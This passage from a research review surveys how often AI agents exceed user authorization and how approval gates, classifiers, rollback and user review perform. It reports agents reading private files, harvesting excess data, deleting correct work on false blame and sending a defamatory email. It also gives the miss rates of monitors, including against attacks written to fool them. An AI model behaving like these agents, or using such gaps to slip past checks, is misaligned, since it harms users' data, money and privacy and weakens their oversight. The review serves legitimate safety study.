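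Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the results. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing its judgements and agreed with it in 97 of them about whether the agent's actions were authorized. In one disputed run, the user had asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person labelled this as going beyond the instruction, but the model didn't.

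### About one run in five

Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the runs. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol (10.5%) and highest for GLM 5.3 (26.6%), both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Average rates varied more across models (15.4% to 23.7%) than across harnesses (18.1% to 19.7%).

The team also repeated 30 of the tasks three times with each combination of model, effort and harness. In 24.3% of these sets, the agent overstepped at least once. If each run had an independent one-in-five risk of overstepping, the figure would be nearly half, so agents probably overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. A developer who tests an agent on the tasks its users give it could therefore find many problems quickly.

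Agents exceeded their instructions about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as in runs where they didn't (about 20%). In one unfinished run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for this quarter's target figure from its workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and then ran out of steps.

Overall, agents exceeded their instructions about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% at low effort to 13.9% at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Developers would have to test the effort setting on their own model before relying on it as a safeguard.

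Higher stakes didn't make agents much more careful. In each of 91 pairs of tasks, the forbidden act caused direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss, in one version and none in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the act was harmful and 20.8% when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

The kind of pressure had a clearer effect. In 87 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or a long inbox, and in 17.6% when the environment contained a malicious instruction or forged authority. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear in only about two in a thousand such comparisons. Agents may overstep less when attacked because developers train models to recognise attacks, whereas ordinary pressure doesn't look suspicious. Defences designed only to stop attackers would not prevent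 oversteps under ordinary pressure.

### Asking the user first

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of the runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after the team adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task.

This association doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. Some tasks may make the limits of the instruction obvious, which could both prompt an agent to ask and make it less likely to overstep. Agents might have behaved just as well on those tasks without asking.

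The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, but in 214 of them it asked only after its first unauthorised act, too late to prevent it. Moving those 214 runs into the group that didn't ask would widen the gap, with overstepping in about 5% of runs where the agent asked and 25% of runs where it didn't. That comparison would also be unfair, because an agent that exceeds its instructions on its second step has had almost no chance to ask.

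The simulated user also refuses every forbidden act, while a real user might be asleep or press "yes" without reading. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real users before anyone attributes the lower rate to asking. A convincing experiment would require a randomly chosen group of agents to ask and compare them with the rest.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested a related problem, in which the instruction is clear but the agent may act on the wrong record. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations match that name. The researchers varied what the agent's search returned. Across tasks of this kind, 36 earlier agents acted in 54% of runs when the search showed one record and noted that there were two matches, and in 20% when it listed both. Because the researchers controlled what each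 agent saw, they could attribute the difference to the search results.

Newer models did much better on this test. When the search mentioned a second record, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always looked it up, and then never acted without knowing which one the user meant. But when the search returned only the first match and didn't mention another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs, so even a careful model could cancel a stranger's flight.

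Zhao and colleagues also tested 13 earlier agents with an action that could be undone. Agents that had held back before became more willing to act. Of the 12 that acted despite the note about a second match, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. This is a problem for any policy that lets agents take reversible actions and notify the user afterwards, because the user can't undo a mistake they don't know about.

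### Stating the limits in advance

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents overstep less often when a request states what they are allowed to do. The requests were harmless, such as tidying a folder that contained both rubbish and the only copy of some passwords. In each of 76 pairs of tasks, the two versions differed only in whether the request stated its limits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model GLM-4.6, overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the stated limits and in none with them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 15.8% and 3.9%.

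The effect was much smaller in the main test of 500 tasks, where wording, files and other details also varied. There, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs without stated limits and 11.8% of runs with explicit limits.

A general rule can also work. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the agents' standing instructions that limited them to what the user's words authorised. When the search reported a second match, agents acted in 9% of runs, down from 54%. But most agents also became much less likely to act when only one record matched, so users would face more hesitation over clear requests.

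### Messages, purchases and file changes

AuthorizationBench includes 34 e-commerce tasks, 28 finance tasks, and others in which the forbidden act is sending a message or posting. But Zhang and colleagues don't report separate rates for messages, purchases, posts and file changes, so their results can't establish whether agents are more careful about acts that bind the user than about deleting files.

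Qu and colleagues report some of these acts separately. In a repeat of their main test, agents overstepped by communicating with others in 0% to 4% of runs on the relevant tasks, depending on the coding product. The corresponding rates were 8% to 36% for deleting too much during a clean-up and 0% to 45% for changing settings.

This is weak evidence that agents are careful about speaking for their users. Only 25 of the tasks concerned communication, and coding work seldom requires messaging an outsider. The logging system could also miss actions on remote services it didn't monitor, and none of the 24 categories covers purchases.

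*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents overstepped in 49.5% of runs on office and productivity tasks, 40.3% on finance and shopping, and 32.4% on social and communication tasks. These categories describe the assigned task, and the overstep may be of a different kind. In one example, a user asks for a draft of a follow-up email, and the agent searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra detail. The search breaches privacy, but nobody would take it as a statement by the user.

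Gathering too much data was the most common overstep for nearly every model in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in about 45% of runs and went beyond the requested task in about 13%. A model can therefore have a high overall rate of overstepping but send unauthorised emails or make unauthorised payments much less often.

Agents can do serious damage with a message. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged case in which an agent emailed a defamatory message to its entire mailing list and others, and tried to publish a post on the same subject. The researchers deliberately provoked failures, so the case shows that this can happen, but not how often.

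### Why the rates differ between tests

| Study | Tasks | Range of overstepping rates | How the researchers chose the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 286, from private life and work | 10.5% to 26.6% | Adapted them from 44 real cases and added a pressure to each |
| Qu and colleagues | 500, in coding | 0.2% to 27.7% | Kept those that could distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one |
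| Cao and colleagues | 648, in seven areas | 3% to 61% | Kept those on which trial agents had overstepped |

The last column explains much of the difference. Cao and colleagues gave every task an attractive but unauthorised shortcut, and dropped any task on which agents overstepped in fewer than two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the highest rate in the final test, was one of the two models used in the trial runs, so the selection may have raised its rate. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and don't present its rates as estimates for ordinary use.

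Agents could complete most of the tasks without overstepping. On 86% of those that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run finished the job within its limits.

Coding tests vary in the same way. *SNARE* (2026) followed up on the work by Qu and colleagues by looking for scenarios likely to make agents overstep. It found overstepping on 19.5% of harmless tasks, compared with an average of 10.8% in the original test.

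The studies also seem to disagree about whether more capable models overstep more. Cao and colleagues found that they do, while Zhang and colleagues found no link between completing tasks and overstepping. The range of models tested probably explains the difference. Cao and colleagues included some weak ones, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed 27% of its tasks. An agent that does very little has few chances to overstep. The models in AuthorizationBench all completed at least 83% of their tasks, so this effect would be hard to see there.

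The evidence on harnesses conflicts more sharply. In the coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source alternative. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands stopping more readily to ask whether it should continue. They had switched off the confirmation prompts in these products, so the 27.7% doesn't apply to Claude Code with its usual approvals. But in AuthorizationBench, which used other tasks and newer models, OpenHands averaged 18.1%, only slightly below the other two harnesses. A harness that keeps an agent within its limits on coding tasks may therefore do little to restrain an agent that handles email.

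The same model can have very different rates in different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest average rate in AuthorizationBench, at 15.4%. But in an OpenAI test of difficult or impossible tasks, it went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the public product's safeguards. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0% on the OpenAI test. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browser and office settings. AuthorizationBench doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, so the benchmark's average of one run in five describes an older generation of models.

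### From test rates to ordinary use

These tests are most useful for comparing models and settings on identical tasks. We can't use their rates to predict how often agents will exceed their instructions on people's real accounts, because nobody knows how often real tasks contain such pressures or shortcuts. The tests may also miss some failures. Zhang and colleagues count only the forbidden acts they listed in advance, and they stop each run after about five minutes or 35 steps, whereas a personal assistant may work for weeks.

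Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers ordinary use, but it measured how often actions were irreversible, not how often agents exceeded their instructions. It examined 998,481 tool calls that developers' software had made through Anthropic's models. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the irreversible share could be quite different for an assistant that manages someone's mail and shopping.

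Multiplying that 0.8% by the 19.2% from AuthorizationBench would not give a real-world rate of unauthorised irreversible acts, because the first is a share of tool calls and the second is a share of whole tasks. Anthropic also didn't check whether the irreversible calls went beyond what the user had asked for. To estimate the real rate, a company would have to randomly sample tasks from consenting users and compare each instruction with everything the agent did.

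## Whether gates and rollback work when tested

In tests, agents overstep often enough that users need protection from their mistakes. Researchers have tested approval gates and rollback for the calls that get past them, mostly in simulations and on coding tasks.

### Replaying recorded runs through a gate

A low-effort way to test a gate is to check logs of past agent runs for where the gate would have stopped the agent. Waghmare and Sufi did this with 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, all by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent had an ordinary task in 1,209 runs, and in the other 949 the benchmark's designers had planted malicious instructions in the material it read.

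The simplest rule tested requires approval for any call that changes something and lets the agent read freely. The paper's own session-aware gate uses the five reversibility classes and also tracks whether the agent has read any data. Once it has, the gate treats any call that could send information out as irreversible, unless the user has approved the destination in advance.

The planted attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

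| Rule | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware gate that treats web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session-aware gate's whole advantage over the simple rule comes from counting a web visit as a possible leak. Without that assumption, it holds the same number of attack actions as the simple rule, as the last row shows. A web visit can send data as well as retrieve it, because the address can contain data. If an agent requests a page from an attacker's site and the address contains the user's password, the attacker gets the password.

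The assumption is reasonable, and it added only 13 requests across the ordinary runs. The number is probably low because the tasks seldom seem to have required the agent to visit a website after reading something. An assistant that compares flights does this constantly, so the same gate could interrupt its user far more often.

Even in these runs, the gate generated many requests. Of the 770 ordinary tasks at which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have gone through without a request. Backing up files before changing them removed only one of the 1,904 requests.

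A replay also can't show that a gate prevents harm, because the recorded calls stay the same even after the gate blocks one. A real agent might give up after a refusal, ask the user, or find another way to get the same result. The replay leaves out the user's decision too, and holding a fraudulent payment doesn't prevent harm if the user then approves it.

### Gates for agents under false accusation

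Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested gates on agents as they worked in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each of the 365 tasks, the agent either takes over correct work or completes and checks the work itself. It then receives a false claim, in a message or a note in the project's files, that this work caused a failure. The agent can't access the system that holds the facts needed to check the claim, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

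In one task, an infrastructure manager blames a website's security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the setting even though it had acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs. The team then tested three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses. The first was a written rule to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work. The second was a gate that held irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed again. The third applied the same gate only when the recent conversation suggested that the agent was giving in to the accusation or ignoring the evidence.

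| Remedy | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work | Runs in which it accepted false blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.89% | 39.39% |
| Written rule | 13.15% | 17.26% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.91% | 23.11% |
| Gate that responds to warning signs | 10.82% | 18.53% |

The gate on irreversible actions cut the damage rate by 72%, but the written rule reduced it almost as much and left fewer false confessions. The gate holds only destructive calls, so the agent can still falsely accept blame in its replies.

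An agent's false confession may do little harm in a coding project if the files survive, but it could do much more in someone's email. Suppose a customer wrongly claims that a shop's packaging broke a vase, and the owner's agent replies, "You're right, that was our fault." The customer may treat the reply as the owner's admission. A gate that covers only deletions would let that email through.

Every accusation in the benchmark is false, so a gate that blocked all corrections would score perfectly on damage. Mao and colleagues leave tests with justified complaints to future work, so it is not yet known how much these remedies would hinder users who need something fixed.

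### A classifier in place of the user

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a second model that decides whether each tool call may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast filter checks each call first. If it flags one, the model reasons through the case before deciding.

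In figures from March 2026, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 calls from Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Because the 17% is based on only nine missed actions, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

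These rates reflect a choice about how often to interrupt people. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of real oversteps but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the reasoning step nearly eliminated those mistaken blocks, though it let more oversteps through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. A better scale of reversibility wouldn't fix this, because the error is about what the user authorised.

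Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later study with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. An obviously dangerous command should be easier to recognise than an overstep that looks like sensible problem-solving, so the classifier's 89% rate may not hold for real oversteps.

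Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, also wrote artificial attacks against the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks used in that test, which makes the result more convincing than a retest on the original set.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode was optional at the time, so users who chose it may have been doing different kinds of work from those who didn't.

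Ambiguous permission seems much harder for the classifier. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test that placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, which may explain some of the misses, but it still missed 70% of unauthorised actions of the kind the classifier reviews. This is a second-hand account of a test on an older model, and the tasks were designed to be unusually difficult, though a request like "Sort out my internet contract" is ambiguous in much the same way.

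All these results come from coding. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but the data it has published covers only Claude Code. A classifier that reliably stops an agent from deleting a database might still let it send a resignation letter.

### Preparing an action so that someone can undo it

If a bad call gets past the gate, the user has to rely on recovery, which the developer has to prepare before the call runs. The simplest way is to back up private files and settings before the agent changes them, though a backup can't retrieve a sent message.

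Another option is staging, in which the agent does everything except the final step. It leaves the email as a draft, the chair in the shopping cart or the post unpublished, and the user completes the action. The action stays reversible while the draft exists, which may not be long if the agent typed it into a web page.

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab that contains unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting controls was lost in all three. Drafts came back reliably when the page had saved every keystroke on the user's computer. If the page had saved only the first edit, the user sometimes got an old version back. An agent should therefore check that the site has saved the latest text before it tells the user that a draft is waiting.

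Delayed sending gives the user a short time to cancel. The harness holds the email in an outbox for perhaps ten minutes, shows the user what it will send and to whom, and sends it unless the user objects. This resembles an approval gate, except that a well-designed gate would not send the email if the user didn't respond.

A delay before sending is convenient for routine messages, since most need no response from the user. It does not protect a user who is asleep or in a meeting when the notice arrives. An eight-hour delay would help the sleeping user but make the assistant too slow to tell a friend "running five minutes late". For a resignation, a draft is safer because nothing is sent until the user acts.

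The remaining approach is compensation, which becomes more complicated when a task has several steps that depend on each other.

### A trip as a saga

Database researchers developed the saga pattern in 1987 for long jobs that a computer can't complete or cancel all at once. A saga divides the job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to language-model agents and illustrates it with a holiday in Germany.

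Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a work trip to Berlin. The agent has to book a $600 flight, reserve a hotel and email the dates to the user's colleagues.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: book the flight | C₁: cancel it | A $100 fee |
| T₂: reserve the hotel | C₂: cancel before the deadline | A record of the reservation |
| T₃: email the colleagues | No true inverse; the agent can send a correction | Whatever the colleagues have read and done |

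If the hotel is full, T₂ fails and the agent runs C₁. The user loses $100, but the colleagues never hear about the trip. If the agent instead emails them right after booking the flight, they already have the dates when the hotel booking fails, and one of them may have moved a client meeting to fit. The agent can send that colleague a correction, but somebody still has to call the client.

The agent should therefore send the email last, after every step that might fail has succeeded. The harness can also hold it for approval once the user can see the confirmed dates.

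This order doesn't help if the user notices the next day that the agent booked the wrong week. The agent then has to work backwards, sending a correction, then cancelling the hotel, then the flight. Reverse order usually makes sense because later steps depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight. But it isn't always cheapest. If free cancellation of the flight ends in ten minutes and the hotel's deadline is tomorrow, the agent should cancel the flight first.

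Compensation can also fail, since the airline's website may be down, or the fare may be non-refundable and carry no legal right to cancel. Chang and Geng have the system save confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines outside the model's context, so that the agent can still find them after a long conversation. The harness could also use these records to estimate the cost of a reversal before booking.

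### When restoring the earlier state destroys later work

Saving a copy seems safer than compensation because it should allow an exact return to the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether that return is always what the user wants. In their file experiment, an agent edited a document, another person sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried three ways to remove the agent's edit.

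Restoring the whole saved file worked when nobody else had edited it, but when someone had, it erased that person's work in all eight trials. A more careful method restored the file only if it hadn't changed since the agent's edit. This protected the later work every time but left the agent's mistake in place.

The third method, a three-way merge, compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four trials where the two had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it made no change and left the decision to a person. The trials used variants of one short text, so they show how each method behaves but not how often it would succeed on real documents.

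The team found similar problems in Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code. The standard command for undoing a commit, or saved version, worked in simple cases. But if the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, undoing it restored the files but lost the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. A programmer who then committed the work again could record it as an ordinary change, with no link to the second line of work.

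If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the same undo command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, but the colleague's file was still on the disk.

The formal definition of reversibility that planning researchers use can count an undo as perfect even when it destroys another person's data. In one database test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table. This met the definition because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A useful definition would also require the undo to preserve whatever other people have legitimately added since then.

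These conflicts get more likely the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, because other people have more time to build on it. An agent that acts first and notifies the user afterwards therefore has to send the notice quickly. The experiments tested only sequential edits, so they don't show what happens if a colleague is typing while the undo runs.

### What SagaLLM, STRATUS and POLAR can undo

SagaLLM has the most ambitious design of the three systems, but its evaluation barely tests rollback. Chang and Geng compared it with four models from 2024 and 2025 on two planning scenarios, a family Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, each with and without a disruption such as a delayed flight. When a traffic accident disrupted the wedding plan, three of the four models produced faulty schedules. One schedule sent a driver to an airport where he had already arrived.

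The experiment supports keeping a record of completed steps outside the model. But the agents made no real bookings, and "rolling back" meant revising a schedule, so the test doesn't show whether cancellations would have gone through or what they would have cost.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that undoing mistakes helps an agent finish its work. Its agents repair faults in cloud services. The system records each change on a stack, so it can undo the most recent one first. It either blocks an action it can't undo or replaces it with a safer one, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

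After each attempted repair of up to 20 commands, STRATUS calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. It keeps the repair if the score has not risen and otherwise undoes the whole repair. In one example, a bad software update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the rollback brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that the score can never end up above its starting value, but the proof assumes that every undo works perfectly, which they acknowledge is difficult to achieve in practice, especially when a change affects outside systems.

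STRATUS, using GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed repair and try again. It solved only two with a single attempt, and three when it could retry without first undoing the failed repair. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining retries with rollback. It also solved nine of 18 problems in a second set, but in eight cases it exploited the fact that restarting a component cleared the artificial fault, which might not work for a real fault.

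POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, searches its handwritten rules for a way to reverse each change, and blocks the call if the reversibility score is too low. It never undoes anything itself. The researchers tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

POLAR improved average task scores in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. It often lowered the scores of the shop's agents, for one model from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because it blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for. The gains may not come from the search for an undo, because an agent that often makes mistakes can score higher simply by doing less. For one airline agent, a version that blocked nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system.

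| System | What it can undo | What it does if no undo exists | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Steps with a compensating action, such as bookings | The design assumes that every step has one | Four scheduling problems, with no real bookings |
| STRATUS | Changes to cloud services | Refuses the action or substitutes one it can undo | 31 repair problems in emulated cloud systems |
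| POLAR | Nothing; it checks whether an undo should exist | Blocks the action | Simulated customer service at three companies |

STRATUS and POLAR also show that refusing every irreversible action suits some jobs better than others. A cloud repair agent can usually find a reversible way to fix a server, but an email assistant under the same rule could never send an email, because sending can't be undone.

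### The missing recipient

Rollback is rare in research on agents that keep information between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 works on such agents and found some rollback mechanism in 27, or about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only correct the agent's own memory or recover from a half-finished task, so fewer can reverse an outside effect such as a payment. Many of the 435 works are about memory and had no particular reason to cover payments or email, so the 6% figure doesn't show how many commercial products offer an undo.

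Almost no tests of gates and rollback include a person who receives something from the agent. Waghmare and Sufi excluded outside observers from their recovery experiments. A language model played the customers in the POLAR tests. Chen and colleagues count a failed repair as leaving no visible trace if the other agents can't see one after STRATUS has undone it, even though a customer whose order failed while the severity score was at 30 would have noticed.

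A file comparison can show that a document has returned to its earlier state, but not whether a manager believes "my assistant sent that by mistake". Researchers could test this by asking people to play managers, sending them an employee's resignation, and following it with a correction after a minute, an hour or a day. Recording what each manager had done before the correction arrived, and whether they believed it, would show how quickly a correction stops working.

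## What users want to approve, and what they do in practice

An approval gate protects users only if they notice when a request is wrong and refuse it. Researchers have studied that decision by asking people to supervise working or simulated agents.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents in a live web environment under four arrangements, which differed in how users divided the work with the agent and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based arrangements, but these arrangements did less to help people stop such an action once they could see it. Whether people stepped in also depended on whether they recognised that a decision was needed, so a user may watch an agent accept a 12-month contract and not object.

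### Which acts people approve

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including inbox work and an airport trip. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond those tasks.

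One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight required actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven oversteps. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved each overstep when asked.

| Overstep | Asked about every action | Asked about ten actions | Wrote their own rules |
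|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

In the first two groups, people approved the public post least often and the phone call by far the most often.

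The people who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of oversteps, about 40%, compared with 60% in the first group and 54% in the second. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. Of the 148 oversteps that went through in this group, only 15 ran automatically.

It isn't clear why they approved so much. The designs differed in several ways, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. People who had chosen "never" didn't see the request, so those who saw it may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole gap, because the group blocked fewer oversteps even if we count the automatic refusals.

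An approval isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who hadn't thought of travel insurance may be glad of the suggestion, and approving it makes the purchase authorised. But in the first two groups, about a quarter of outcomes didn't match the preferences people had stated beforehand. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling is a poor measure of how much a gate blocks.

### What people say they would delegate

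Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do. Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

Travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37, personal finance 2.07 and mental health 1.51. A quarter of respondents would hand over their communication task entirely, compared with 17% for finance. The communication score covers five tasks, so it doesn't show whether people would let an agent write to a relative. Workplace tasks, which included drafting a request for a pay adjustment, scored lower, at 1.96. All the respondents had used AI before, and 62% had a positive view of it, so the general public may be more reluctant.

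People described in their own words how the AI should do the task, and in 48% of the usable answers they asked it to carry out the work itself. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this combination of delegation and control, but people explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision for themselves in only 8.8% of answers.

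When asked directly, however, 67% of 153 frequent chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) endorsed overseeing automated actions. People may want an approval step when someone mentions it but not think to ask for one. A developer who relied only on users' unprompted requests would therefore probably build too few approval steps.

### How often an agent should ask

Checking every step wastes time, while checking only at the end can mean repeating most of the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, turned this trade-off into a formula. If the user last checked the work after step i and next checks it after step j, the expected time to finish correctly is:

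T[i, j] = confirmation time + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × (diagnosis + correction + redoing steps m to j + R(m − 1))

The sum runs over every step since the last check, and R(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step k. The model assumes that one error spoils all the steps after it until someone fixes it.

The shopping task in the paper has eight steps of 20 seconds each. The agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, so it completes all eight correctly in 34% of attempts. Suppose the user needs five seconds to inspect a step when looking for an error. If the user checks only at the end, finding errors and repeating steps takes an average of 122 seconds. An extra check after the fourth step reduces this to 70 seconds, so it saves time if the check takes less than about 50 seconds.

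With an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the same extra check reduces the average from nine seconds to five, so it saves time only if the user can do it in under four seconds. As agents improve, saving time largely stops being a reason for frequent checks.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. When people checked at the times the model recommended, the average completion time fell from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 preferred these checks to a single check at the end. Most of the benefit came from catching early errors. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task slightly slower.

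The formula counts only time and assumes the agent can redo a bad step. Under it, a very accurate agent could send a resignation and check with the user afterwards. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

A rough calculation supports them. If an agent has a 1% chance of sending $500 to the wrong person, who won't return it, the expected loss is $5. A ten-second check costs about eight cents for someone who values their time at $30 an hour. Even if the user caught only one bad payment in seven, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, the check would prevent about 70 cents of expected loss.

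This calculation assumes that the user reviews every request equally carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead models a reviewer who gets tired, and finds that sending too many actions for approval can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the user with requests.

### When approval becomes a habit

People were approving requests without much attention before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reviews earlier security research, which found that few people pay attention to permission screens when they install an app. People also tend to accept consent dialogs that look familiar.

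In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers who were interviewed or surveyed also said they had given up reviewing information in agents' approval requests because of fatigue, time pressure or too much detail. Some clicked through familiar prompts, so repeated approval didn't necessarily mean they trusted the agent more.

Other users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. Incident reports like these can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

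*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which the paper interprets as a sign of habit. But better code would also need fewer comments, and the paper doesn't entirely rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified.

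Yan's experiment, which simulated one day, found no such decline. People who answered all 18 requests blocked at least as many oversteps as those who answered ten. But they spent less than two and a half minutes in total on their decisions, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of requests.

### What Anthropic's logs show

In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

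Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to intervening when something needs attention. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, offer some support for this view. The 17 experienced developers they interviewed also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

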